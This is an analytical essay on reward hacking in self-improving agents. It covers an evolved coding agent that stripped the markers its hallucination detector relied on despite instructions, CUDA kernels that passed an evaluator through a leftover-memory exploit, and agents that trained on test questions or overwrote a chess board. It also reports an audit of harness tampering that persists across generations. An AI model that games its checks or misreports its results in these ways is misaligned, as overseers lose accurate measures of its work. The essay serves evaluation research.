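Node 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications to the original agent. Zhang and colleagues found that the second modification had removed the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. They call this objective hacking, meaning reward hacking in a self-improvement loop.

The published edit is short. The harness's old code recorded a tool's name, input and result, then Claude's response, each under its own marker. The new code replaces the markers with plain labels such as "tool_invocation" but keeps all the other information about the tool calls. It also skips Claude's response if it contains no text, which is a small but sensible improvement.

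| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a real tool call | Name, input and result, with markers | Name, input and result, without markers |
| What Claude can copy when it fakes a call | The markers | The new labels |
| What the detector finds in Claude's text | Markers | Nothing |
| Verdict on a faked call | Hallucination | Clean log |

After the edit, Claude could still invent tool calls without being detected, because the markers the detector searched for no longer appeared anywhere. All three tasks therefore received the point for a clean log.

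It is less clear how node 114 earned the other point. If the harness had confirmed real tool use by looking for the markers, an agent without markers should have failed. The paper describes this check in a single phrase and does not print the function. The check may have counted tool calls in some other way, or it may have tested whether every recorded call used a tool, which is trivially true when the record contains no calls that it recognises.

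### Intent or a careless rewrite

Sakana AI describes the edit as "sabotaging" the detection function. The word suggests a plan, and there is some evidence of one. The agent had an explicit instruction about the markers. Its edit also included the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which shows that it did not delete them by accident in the middle of a larger change.

To plan to fool the detector, the agent would also have needed some idea of how the detector worked, and it could not see the checking functions. It might have guessed, because a capable programmer who is asked to reduce hallucinations and told not to touch certain markers could work out what the markers are for. The evaluation logs that guide each modification might also have contained hints. But nothing in the published code or its comments refers to detection or scoring.

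The comments present the edit as a cleanup, and it is reasonable engineering, since programmers often prefer structured records to text with markers in it. The change could plausibly have helped with the assigned problem too. Claude was imitating the text format of earlier tool calls, so an agent might remove that format to stop the imitation. An edit made for this reason would be a sincere attempt at a fix that accidentally disabled the only check able to show whether it had worked.

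This account does not yet explain why Claude broke the instruction. The paper reports that the agents had instructions "not to change the special tokens" but does not give the full wording. Read narrowly, those words could mean only that the markers must keep their exact text. The published edit would fit that reading, because it stops using the markers without redefining them. A careful engineer would have seen that this defeated the instruction's purpose, or would have asked. Claude may have read the instruction too literally, lost track of it or given it too little weight.

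The loop divides the work between models, which makes it even harder to tell where any intent lay. If this run used the same diagnosis step as the main ones, as the paper implies, then o1 proposed a change and Claude carried it out. o1 could have specified dropping the markers, or Claude could have added that step while implementing a more general request about logging. The text of o1's request would be the best evidence of which happened. The paper does not print it, but Zhang and colleagues' code repository links to a folder of model outputs from the paper's experiments, where someone could look for it.

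Based on the evidence in the paper, the agent more likely disregarded an instruction in its rewrite than schemed to deceive. This is still a worse failure than the AI Scientist's edit to its time limit, because this time the designers had said what not to change.

### What selection contributed

Selection can explain how such an edit ranked first without reference to motives. The loop made 150 attempts to improve a score that depended on the agent's logs. An agent trying to catch fake tool calls has good reason to change how it records real ones, so it isn't surprising that one of many rewrites of the logging code dropped the markers. Most programmers reviewing the change would have asked whether anything depended on the old format, but the loop judged it only by its score, which was perfect.

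This explanation has limits. Node 114 was only two edits away from the original agent, so selection did not build the exploit up gradually from smaller ones. Its high number suggests that the loop found it late, after returning to an early branch of the archive. The node probably had no descendants, because the published rule excludes agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, and Zhang and colleagues report that they changed only the scoring function and the number of tasks for this experiment. If so, that was luck, since an exploit that worked on only two of the three tasks would have averaged about 1.33 and could have remained eligible to be a parent.

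Selection also doesn't explain why Claude wrote an edit that its instructions ruled out. Selection can favour an exploit only after something produces it, and here a language model did so by following instructions imperfectly. The confused-coding and selection readings therefore describe different stages of the same event. A better model might make the bad edit less often, but a long enough search would still find it and select it for its score.

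### The builders' argument from Goodhart's law

Zhang and colleagues see node 114 as support for the view that optimising quantitative measures often leads to "undesirable or pathological outcomes", and they connect it with Goodhart's law.

They held this view before they built the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it comes from research on open-ended search. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about measures of novelty and diversity. Researchers in the field want systems that keep discovering interesting things, so they have tried to write formulas for these qualities and have rewarded systems for high scores. The systems often score well without finding anything interesting. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. *OMNI* proposes asking a language model what people would find interesting, because no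 formula had captured it.

Lehman and Stanley argued in *Abandoning objectives* (2011) that an objective can steer a search into a dead end. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze may enter a blind alley that ends just short of the exit and stay there, because the real route leads away at first. Researchers call this problem deception, though the term doesn't imply intent. It differs from gaming because the measure of distance is accurate and the robot hasn't exploited it.

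The main SWE-bench run shows why deception matters in this kind of search. The best agent's lineage twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent, at iterations 4 and 56. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped the search get past these dips. A version of the loop that always built on the current best agent reached 39.7 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for the main run.

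However, an archive does not correct a wrong score. In the hallucination experiment, the archive kept an early branch available, and node 114 descended from it. The history of open-endedness research therefore supports the builders' distrust of objectives more than it supports their remedy, the archive, at least where exploits are concerned.

Node 114 is a clear example of Goodhart's law, in the form where a change alters the measurement without altering the thing it measures. But it is a single case, so it does not show that such gaming happens often. The designers had built a new detector with one fragile assumption, that the markers would stay in the log, and had left the code that wrote the markers open to editing. The same run also produced node 96, which raised its score partly by doing what the designers wanted.

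### The objection from transfer

Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the gains in their main runs were mostly real. They tested the best agents with other language models and on a benchmark that had not been used to select them. This is some evidence against the idea that optimising a score tends to produce pathological results, because the main runs also optimised a score.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
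|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The most persuasive result is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot. This was almost as good as the agent evolved on Polyglot, even though the loop had never scored the SWE-bench agent on a Polyglot task. Memorising answers from SWE-bench's private tests or exploiting its scoring code would not have helped on Polyglot, but better file-editing tools help on both benchmarks.

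The Polyglot agent's record is much weaker. It gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and little more than one point on Polyglot itself when another model replaced o3-mini. These results give less reason to rule out gaming, but they don't necessarily mean that it occurred. An agent can adapt to the habits of one model, and a better harness for o3-mini may not help Claude much.

Testing whether gains transfer to other tasks can also miss shortcuts. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that depend on a particular task from shortcuts that depend on how a whole benchmark works. The second kind still works on held-out tasks, because those tasks share the same flaw. Moving from SWE-bench to Polyglot is a harder test than moving to new SWE-bench tasks, but both benchmarks score an agent by running tests on its code, so this test would miss a weakness they share.

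A higher score can also come from extra attempts rather than a better design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a later method for evolving harnesses on a set of terminal tasks. When test results were available as feedback, the evolved harness raised the average score for a single attempt from 67.6 to 69.7 per cent. The original harness reached 82.0 per cent with five attempts, using the tests to choose a successful one. The study did not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose gains were far larger and started from a much cruder agent. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent also makes several attempts at each task, and the comparisons in its paper vary how the loop searches without giving the original agent the same extra attempts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from trying more often.

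In a 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues flagged possible tampering in 63.1 per cent of the main runs' iterations, so some edits may have been unsound even if the agent's coding ability really improved. Still, the transfer results are strong evidence that the SWE-bench agent did not reach 50 per cent mainly by gaming its score.

They offer no such support for the hallucination experiment, for which the paper reports no test of the agents with a separate detector. That experiment used the same loop as the main runs and also selected for high scores, but it scored agents differently. On SWE-bench, the benchmark's own tests checked the code that an agent had written for someone else's project, so changing the agent's logging could not make broken code pass. In the hallucination experiment, the detector checked a log that the agent's own code had produced, so an agent could get a high score by changing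 how it kept its records.

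## The AI CUDA Engineer: gaming as a fault in the evaluator

The AI CUDA Engineer wrote small programs for graphics chips, and separate code tested and timed them. It had no role in its own scoring comparable to that of the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, which could edit the code that kept its records. Sakana AI announced speedups of 10 to 100 times in February 2025, but admitted within days that the system had nonetheless exploited a flaw in the testing code. The episode is the main support for the view that exploits are ordinary software bugs, which the builders of an evaluator can find and fix.

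### How the system evolves kernels

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, which makes it well suited to running neural networks. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Most AI researchers never write kernels and instead use PyTorch, a software library with ready-made kernels for common operations.

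Specialists can sometimes write faster kernels themselves in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. For example, PyTorch might use three kernels to multiply two matrices, add a constant and set negative numbers to zero. Each kernel writes its result to memory for the next one to read. A single kernel that does all three steps avoids these intermediate reads and writes. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

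In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe a system that writes such kernels automatically. They tested it on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks written in PyTorch. Level 1 covers basic operations, level 2 short sequences of them, and level 3 whole neural networks. Each task is to write a kernel that gives the same output as the PyTorch code, known as the reference, in less time. The speedup is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's.

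The system first translates the reference into a working CUDA kernel. If a translation fails, a language model summarises the error and the system tries again. Evolution starts from the first working kernel. In each round, the prompt contains up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest so that a model can infer what made the later ones faster. Some prompts also include an instruction to combine several good kernels. A group of language models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then proposes four new kernels. The evaluator compiles each one, compares its output with the reference's and times it. The system stores the best kernels in an archive and draws examples from it when working on other tasks. The whole process costs about $15 per kernel in model fees and takes less than two hours.

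### The claims and the correction

Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. The company said the system's kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

The typical speedup was much smaller. For 186 of the 250 tasks, the system found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own, and the median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times. The large figures came from a few operations. On the web page for the kernel archive, Lange and colleagues advertise speedups of 381 times for one kind of normalisation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

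Sakana AI also published more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its tests, and users of the social network X soon began running them. They found that one kernel, advertised as about 150 times faster than PyTorch, was about 3 times slower. The kernel also failed the correctness check when they ran it before the reference version instead of after it. Lange and colleagues credit a user called main_horse with identifying the problem.

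In a statement issued by 24 February, which Halfacree quotes at length, the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The company added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers", and promised a revised paper. The builders also added an admission to their original report, but there they put the exploit at "a small percentage of cases" and left out the apology.

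Sakana AI's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a much lower estimate of the real gains. He said preliminary results put them "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia article.

### How a kernel passed without computing anything

The exploit depended on how a GPU's memory is shared out. Suppose the task is to double every number in a list, and the evaluator picks the numbers 3, 8, 1 and 5. In simplified form, the test then runs like this:

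1. The evaluator runs the reference, which writes the correct answer (6, 16, 2, 10) into a block of GPU memory.
2. The evaluator saves a copy of the answer, and PyTorch marks the original block as free. Wiping the block would take time, so PyTorch leaves the old numbers in it.
3. The new kernel needs somewhere to put its output, so its code asks PyTorch for an empty block of the same size. "Empty" means only that nothing else is using the block. PyTorch hands over the one that has just become free.
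4. The kernel runs but writes nothing.
5. The evaluator reads the block, finds 6, 16, 2 and 10, and compares them with its saved copy. They match, so the kernel passes.
6. The kernel did no work, so the timer records almost no time and the speedup looks enormous.

Running the kernel first stops the trick from working at step 3. The reference has not yet produced an answer, so the block holds zeros or leftovers from an earlier calculation, and the comparison fails. A genuine kernel passes in either order because it overwrites every number in the block. This also explains how a kernel could be both 150 times faster and 3 times slower, since it is slow only when it has to do the calculation.

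All of this can happen without a model planning to cheat. A kernel can fail to write any output because of a common programming mistake. For example, if it requests more parallel threads than the chip allows, the GPU never starts it. This evaluator could give the broken kernel a top score instead of rejecting it, as a sound evaluator would, and the loop would then show it to the models as the fastest example so far.

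Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, a newsletter on AI research, took the episode as a case of an AI system that "marked its own homework", although the evaluator did the marking, and did it badly. Clark compared the episode with a Palisade Research experiment in which language models had to beat a strong chess program. One of them, o1-preview, sometimes won by replacing its opponent or overwriting the positions on the board. The comparison is loose, because the chess-playing model changed the files that held the game, whereas the kernel changed nothing and used what was already in memory.

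### The warning signs

Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana AI had run its benchmarking twice and got very different results, which he said should have made the team stop and think. A kernel that does the same work in each run should take about the same time, so very different timings mean that either the timer is unreliable or the work changed between runs.

The advertised 147-times speedup for multiplying triangular matrices was also suspiciously large. Multiplying two ordinary matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. If both are lower triangular, only about a sixth of those multiplications don't involve a zero, so a kernel that skips the zeros can save a factor of about 6. To reach 147, it would also have to use the chip some 25 times more efficiently than PyTorch's matrix multiplication, which experts have tuned for years. In other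 experiments in Lange and colleagues' February report, the best kernels for this task had speedups of between 0.44 and about 4.4 times.

Some reference code is very slow, so a big speedup does not prove that something is wrong. METR ran its own kernel-writing agent on KernelBench, removed the flawed tasks it could find, and still got one 30x speedup.

METR had also published a description of the memory exploit six days before Sakana AI's release. When its researchers checked their agent's kernels by hand, they found one that was "way too fast". They believed its output had landed in the memory the reference had just used, which gave it the answer "for free", and they threw the result out. Lange and colleagues cite METR's work in their February report. Sakana AI had also discarded some early results in which its own system reused PyTorch's output, according to Halfacree's original article.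 The builders knew this kind of exploit was possible and thought they had dealt with it.

### Flawed tasks

The memory exploit relied on a fault in the testing code. KernelBench's tasks also had faults, and these affected the average score more.

One fault was the tolerance of the correctness test. KernelBench accepted an output if every number in it was within 0.01 of the reference's. That is reasonable for most tasks, because two correct kernels may round numbers differently. But one task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. When the list has thousands of entries, nearly every share is smaller than 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros can pass.

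In other tasks the answer hardly depended on the input, so a kernel could return one stored answer every time. METR removed 45 tasks for reasons like these. Lange and colleagues knew about METR's filter but chose not to apply it, so they could compare their results with KernelBench's published ones. They wrote that they had instead checked their best kernels for trivial or exploitative code.

In September 2025, the team returned to these tasks in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 first- and second-level tasks, and it achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times, well ahead of a rival model specially trained to write kernels. When they excluded the tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels on the excluded tasks had speedups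 of 50 to 120 times that the team calls fake.

The paper prints two of these kernels in full. The faster one, with a 124x speedup, is for a task that processes three-dimensional data, averages the results down to a single number at each position, and then applies softmax. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the kernel fills in a constant. Its code still includes the earlier calculation, but the output does not depend on it, so a compiler can delete it. The model disclosed the shortcut in a code comment, which notes that softmax on a single value is "always 1.0".

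The other kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one and runs 51 times faster than the reference. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying by it just scales each row of the other matrix. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies everything, including the zeros, while the kernel scales the rows directly. The kernel gives the right answer for every input and does all the work the task requires, so it is a good optimisation of inefficient code. Lange and colleagues nevertheless present it as cheating.

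The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 shows how much the average speedup depended on flawed tasks, but it does not measure how much of the gain came from gaming. The published lists of flawed tasks cover nearly 90 of the 200, and most are listed only because a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged their reference code inefficient. The excluded speedups therefore come both from kernels that skipped the intended work and from kernels that did it sensibly.

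The lists reflect badly on the February report. Its second-level highlights were four kernels with speedups of about 7 to 85 times. All four tasks, including the softmax task, appear on the September list, as does the diagonal matrix task mentioned in the February report's opening summary. The team's check for trivial code had missed at least one kernel type that was easy to recognise after working through the task's mathematics.

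### The new tests and checkers

Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark called robust-kbench. KernelBench tests each kernel on inputs of one fixed size. Robust-kbench varies the input sizes and the network's starting values, so a kernel can't pass by storing an answer that suits one case. It also measures running time in several ways and compares the results, which addresses Beyer's complaint. Its tasks come from practical networks, such as an image classifier and parts of the language model Llama. Some tasks cover the backward pass, the calculations used to train a network, which KernelBench leaves out.

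On these tasks, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, with smaller gains on the backward pass. The team optimised each kernel for one input size and then tested it on others. Kernels for two simple operations lost part of their advantage at the other sizes, while one for a larger block of an image network kept it. The first two were not exploits, but a benchmark with a single input size would have overstated their usefulness.

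The team also added three language models that check a kernel's code before it runs. One looks for code that won't compile, one for improper use of memory and one for wrong numerical results. The team tuned each model's prompt on 30 kernels, half of them good and half bad.

| Checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compilation | 0.82 |
| Memory access | 0.80 |
| Numerical correctness | 0.73 |

With only 30 kernels, these figures are imprecise. An accuracy of 0.73 means about 22 right answers, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.86. Lange and colleagues report that the checkers also worked on about 20 kernels they had not seen.

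In the loop, the models propose eight kernels per round, and the four with the most approvals from the checkers go on to tests on a GPU. For the forward pass, this raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 per cent to 80–85 per cent. The checkers save time, since compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute. They offer less protection against exploits, because they look for ordinary mistakes. All three could correctly approve the softmax kernel, since it compiles, uses memory properly and produces the right numbers.

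### The case for repair

The builders blame the benchmark for the exploits. Lange and colleagues cite "exploitable loopholes in the benchmark design", and Sakana AI responded in both February and September by building better tests. NIST, the US standards agency, also holds evaluators responsible for making scoring functions that capture what they intend and resist gaming.

Several facts support treating this gaming as a fault in the evaluator. The kernels did not alter the evaluator or violate an instruction. Each known exploit has an identifiable cause and is usually easy to fix. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the notes to a revised version of the benchmark, lists four common patterns, shown in the first four rows of the table below. The last row shows the fault in the softmax task.

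| What the kernel does | Why it passes | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Writes nothing and inherits the reference's answer | The old answer is still in memory | Overwrite the memory first, or run the kernel before the reference |
| Does its work in a queue that the timer ignores | The clock stops too early | Wait for every queue to finish |
| Calls PyTorch's own kernels instead of a new one | The output is correct | Record which kernels actually run |
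| Includes a new kernel but never calls it | The output is correct | Record which kernels actually run |
| Returns a constant | The task has the same answer for every input | Change the task |

The Stanford researchers made several repairs of this sort. They rearranged tasks in which softmax followed an average, so that the output would depend on the input. They also added an option to test kernels on a wider range of random numbers. Finally, they enlarged dozens of tasks that had been so small that they finished in microseconds, with most of the measured time spent starting the kernel. One simple operation went from 0.013 to about 7 milliseconds, long enough to measure a real difference in speed.

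A more general defence is to work out how fast any honest kernel could possibly be. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The multiplication needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second:

137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

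The multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the numbers in and out of memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but it can happen at the same time, so something is wrong if a kernel finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds. Nobody has to know the exploit in advance to use this check. It would catch a kernel that does nothing, whether the cause was leftover memory or a faulty timer. But it catches only impossibly fast kernels, so one that skips half the multiplication and finishes in 0.15 milliseconds would pass.

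### The limits of repair

The same notes also contain the best evidence against confidence in the repair view. The Stanford researchers write that when they patch known exploits, "new ones emerge, often even harder to detect". They consider it an open problem to build a scoring system that resists determined gaming, and they strongly recommend inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand, even after it has passed every automated check. The memory exploit was still on their list of common patterns after METR and Sakana AI had both described it. It may not work on every evaluator, but new evaluators can have the same flaw.

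Some faults are also hard to call bugs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) discusses a KernelBench task that begins with a large matrix multiplication. Later steps reduce each row to its largest value and then subtract the average of that single value, which is the value itself. The result is always zero, and the last step leaves zero unchanged. A kernel that skips the multiplication and writes zeros is correct for every input, so no correctness test could reject it. The designers wanted a fast matrix multiplication, but the task they wrote doesn't require one.

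Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA left that task out of their study. They also left out another second-level task, number 24, because it allowed an unintended shortcut. Lange and colleagues had looked for this kind of problem and made a long list of flawed tasks, but number 24 is not on it. Unless the task changed between versions of the benchmark, their filter missed it.

For the remaining 59 tasks, the NVIDIA team screened every kernel. They flagged any that ran more than 10 per cent faster than the theoretical limit, and used a language model to compare the code with a description of the work it was supposed to do. They also checked a record of what ran on the GPU to find kernels that only called PyTorch's own library. Without this screening, their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. The agents in these experiments, from the winter of 2025–26, were still exploiting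 KernelBench's weaknesses, although those weaknesses were well known by then.

Hari and colleagues also wanted to compare their results with Sakana AI's archive, which labels kernels as correct or incorrect. They downloaded it in March 2026, a year after the exploit became public, but still did not rely on the labels. For each task, they had a language model review the fastest kernel marked correct. If the model flagged the kernel for gaming the benchmark or merely calling PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

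Even this screening has a gap, because the team did not rerun Sakana AI's kernels and used the speedups the company had reported. A reviewer who only reads the code can spot a kernel that returns a constant, but will find it much harder to spot one that looks complete yet never starts because it is launched incorrectly. Such a kernel could have benefited from the memory exploit.

So the repair view is right about individual exploits but too optimistic about evaluators as a whole. METR, Sakana AI, Stanford and NVIDIA each found faults that someone else had missed or had not yet fixed. The view also leaves out the effect of selection. The February team's loop tested about 30,000 kernels and favoured the fastest, whereas a human engineer who wrote ten kernels might have used the same faulty evaluator for years without noticing its faults.

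### The same fault outside kernels

Some evaluators are easier to repair permanently. One is the verifier in Georgiev and colleagues' AlphaEvolve experiments that checked a condition only at separate points. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, but it drops to −1 halfway between them. Adding more points doesn't solve the problem, because a function that oscillates faster will pass that test too.

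A verifier can instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound for the function over each whole interval. If every bound is above zero, the function is positive everywhere, and no candidate can game the check. This works because "positive everywhere" is exactly what the mathematicians wanted. Kernel designers have no equally precise definition of the intended work, so they keep having to fix their evaluators.

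PostTrainBench (2026) presents a harder problem. It gives an agent a language model that has had only basic training and a fixed time to improve it, then scores the improved model on standard tests. Some agents trained their model on the test questions. Others downloaded and submitted a model that somebody else had already improved. In both cases the scoring code can measure the submitted model's test results accurately. The fault is that the score depends only on the finished model, while the designers also care how the agent produced it. To catch these exploits, an evaluator has to examine the agent's training data and trace where the model came from, as well as run the test.

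## Whether exploits persist and spread across generations

The competing explanations of these episodes imply different outcomes after an exploit appears. If exploits are slips by a confused model or faults in one evaluator, each should be isolated and do harm only until somebody notices it. If selection produces them, they should accumulate over a long run, because an exploit that survives scoring can pass to later generations. Node 114 cannot settle the question because it probably had no descendants. Answering it requires checking many runs, one change at a time.

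### An audit of harness changes

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues made such a check using the published files of five systems. They treated all the edits a system made in one iteration as a single change. They labeled each suspect edit with the obligation it broke and with which of the harness's five functions it affected, such as evaluation or recording.

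| Obligation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows its set procedure |
| Authorization and access | An action stays within its permitted boundary |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
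| Provenance | A result carries the right source, run and version |
| Completeness | Every required item is present |

The agent that overwrites its accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it gets the labels "recording", because the saving step goes wrong, and "representational fidelity", because the saved number no longer matches the result. Neither label depends on what the model intended or whether the edit helped the agent, so tampering in this sense is broader than an exploit. An edit that accidentally drops failed runs from a log would count, even if the agent's score stayed the same.

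Real harness changes come without verified labels, so the team made its own test data. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. The two edits in a pair go in the same place and seem to do the same job, but only one breaks an obligation. This makes it harder for an auditor to score well just by recognising GPT 5.6 Sol's coding style. The test set has about 1,800 examples for each of the auditor's two tasks, which are judging a marked piece of code and finding the bad lines in a whole change with nothing marked.

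The team tested eight general-purpose language models and two smaller models trained on their data. These are some of the results:

| Auditor | Accuracy on marked code | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
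| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

Even the good auditors named the right function or obligation only about half the time. Wang and colleagues chose GPT 5.6 Luna for the real audit, mainly because of its price. Searching the test set for bad lines cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol.

### How far to trust the rates

Luna reported tampering in all five systems. ADAS searches for new agent designs, and AFlow searches for better workflows, which are arrangements of language model calls. HyperAgents is the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. ScientistOne is an automated research system that does not evolve its own harness, but its agents can modify the workspace where they carry out a task.

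| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown: no record of parents |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The rates in the first column depend heavily on Luna's false alarms, because a change can contain many edits and one flag is enough. As an illustration, suppose a change consists of ten harmless edits, and Luna has an independent 6.3 per cent chance of flagging each:

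1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

Luna would falsely report tampering in about 48 per cent of such changes. With 15 harmless edits, the figure would be about 62 per cent, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate.

The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the harmless edits in the test were decoys placed exactly where tampering would go, and ordinary edits probably look less suspicious. Independent false alarms also fit the findings poorly. If they were common enough to affect 73.6 per cent of HyperAgents' iterations, they would produce at least 1.3 findings per iteration on average, but Luna reported 0.94. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the reported rates too low. The team inspected a sample of Luna's real findings by hand, but the rates rest on one model's judgement.

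Comparisons between the systems are somewhat safer because the same auditor, Luna, checked all of them. But larger changes give Luna more chances to flag something, correctly or not, so differences in edit size could explain part of the gap between AFlow and the others.

A correct finding is not necessarily an exploit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30 per cent of findings, the largest share, concerned recording. The audit covered only the main runs, where an agent could not raise its score by changing its logs, so the audit's findings are compatible with the evidence that most of the gains on SWE-bench were real.

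An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) checks how common empty gains are without using a model as auditor. Agents optimised code against public tests, while the researchers held back a separate set of tasks. The public score rose without any gain on the hidden tasks in 73.8 per cent of the optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design. Some of these cases may be luck or overfitting, and they involve the code the agents were optimising, whereas Wang and colleagues studied the agents' own harnesses. Still, the results make it more plausible that empty gains are common.

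### What the best agents inherit

Wang and colleagues tested whether tampering lasts by tracing the ancestors of the best agent at each iteration and counting the findings still active in that agent's code. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the count rose over the run. Some findings entered the lineage in the first ten iterations and were still there at the end, 80 to 100 iterations later. AFlow's runs lasted 20 iterations or fewer, and several of its final workflows had no findings.

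This is good evidence that a bad edit can affect later agents. A child starts with a copy of its parent's code, so a flaw stays until a later edit removes it. If the flaw doesn't lower the score, the loop won't favor agents without it. Flaws from the first few iterations can spread especially widely because many later agents descend from those early ones.

The lineage counts are weaker evidence that exploits compound. At the average rates, about three changes to the Darwin Gödel Machine would introduce 3.5 findings, and five or six changes to HyperAgents would introduce 5.2. Lineages of that length would reach these totals even if tampering had no effect on selection. To show compounding, the auditors would have to find that agents with tampered code had more descendants than equally capable clean ones, or had children that were more likely to tamper again. The lineage counts do not measure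 either.

### HyperAgents and the editable improvement procedure

HyperAgents lets its agents edit more than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Zhang and colleagues replaced the older system's fixed diagnosis step with a "meta agent", which modifies agents. The meta agent belongs to the same program as the "task agent", which does the scored work, so the meta agent can rewrite itself too. Its initial prompt is a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It has access to the whole archive, including past results, and to the number of iterations remaining.

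The meta agent may change the prompts, tools, memory, logging and control flow of both parts. It cannot change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also cannot change how the system chooses parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these components partly to "prevent evaluation gaming".

An agent can now inherit a way of improving as well as the improvements themselves. To test whether this matters, the team evolved agents on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then gave the evolved meta agents a new task, improving a program that grades solutions to mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, the evolved meta agents raised the program's score from zero to 0.63, whereas the original meta agent typically made no progress. Transferring the meta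 agent without its task agent led to a score of 0.62. The program initially scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that.

A good procedure for improving agents can therefore carry over to a new field, and a bad one might too, though the experiment did not look for that. The evidence that even legitimate improvements compound is weak. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, runs that began with evolved agents reached 0.64 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

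The audit attributes 59 per cent of HyperAgents' findings to evaluation, which is surprising for a system whose evaluator is off limits. This may be because the agents have scoring code of their own. Some judge papers as their task, and some built trackers to compare the results of earlier generations. A faulty edit to a tracker could leave the official score unchanged but mislead later meta agents about which changes work.

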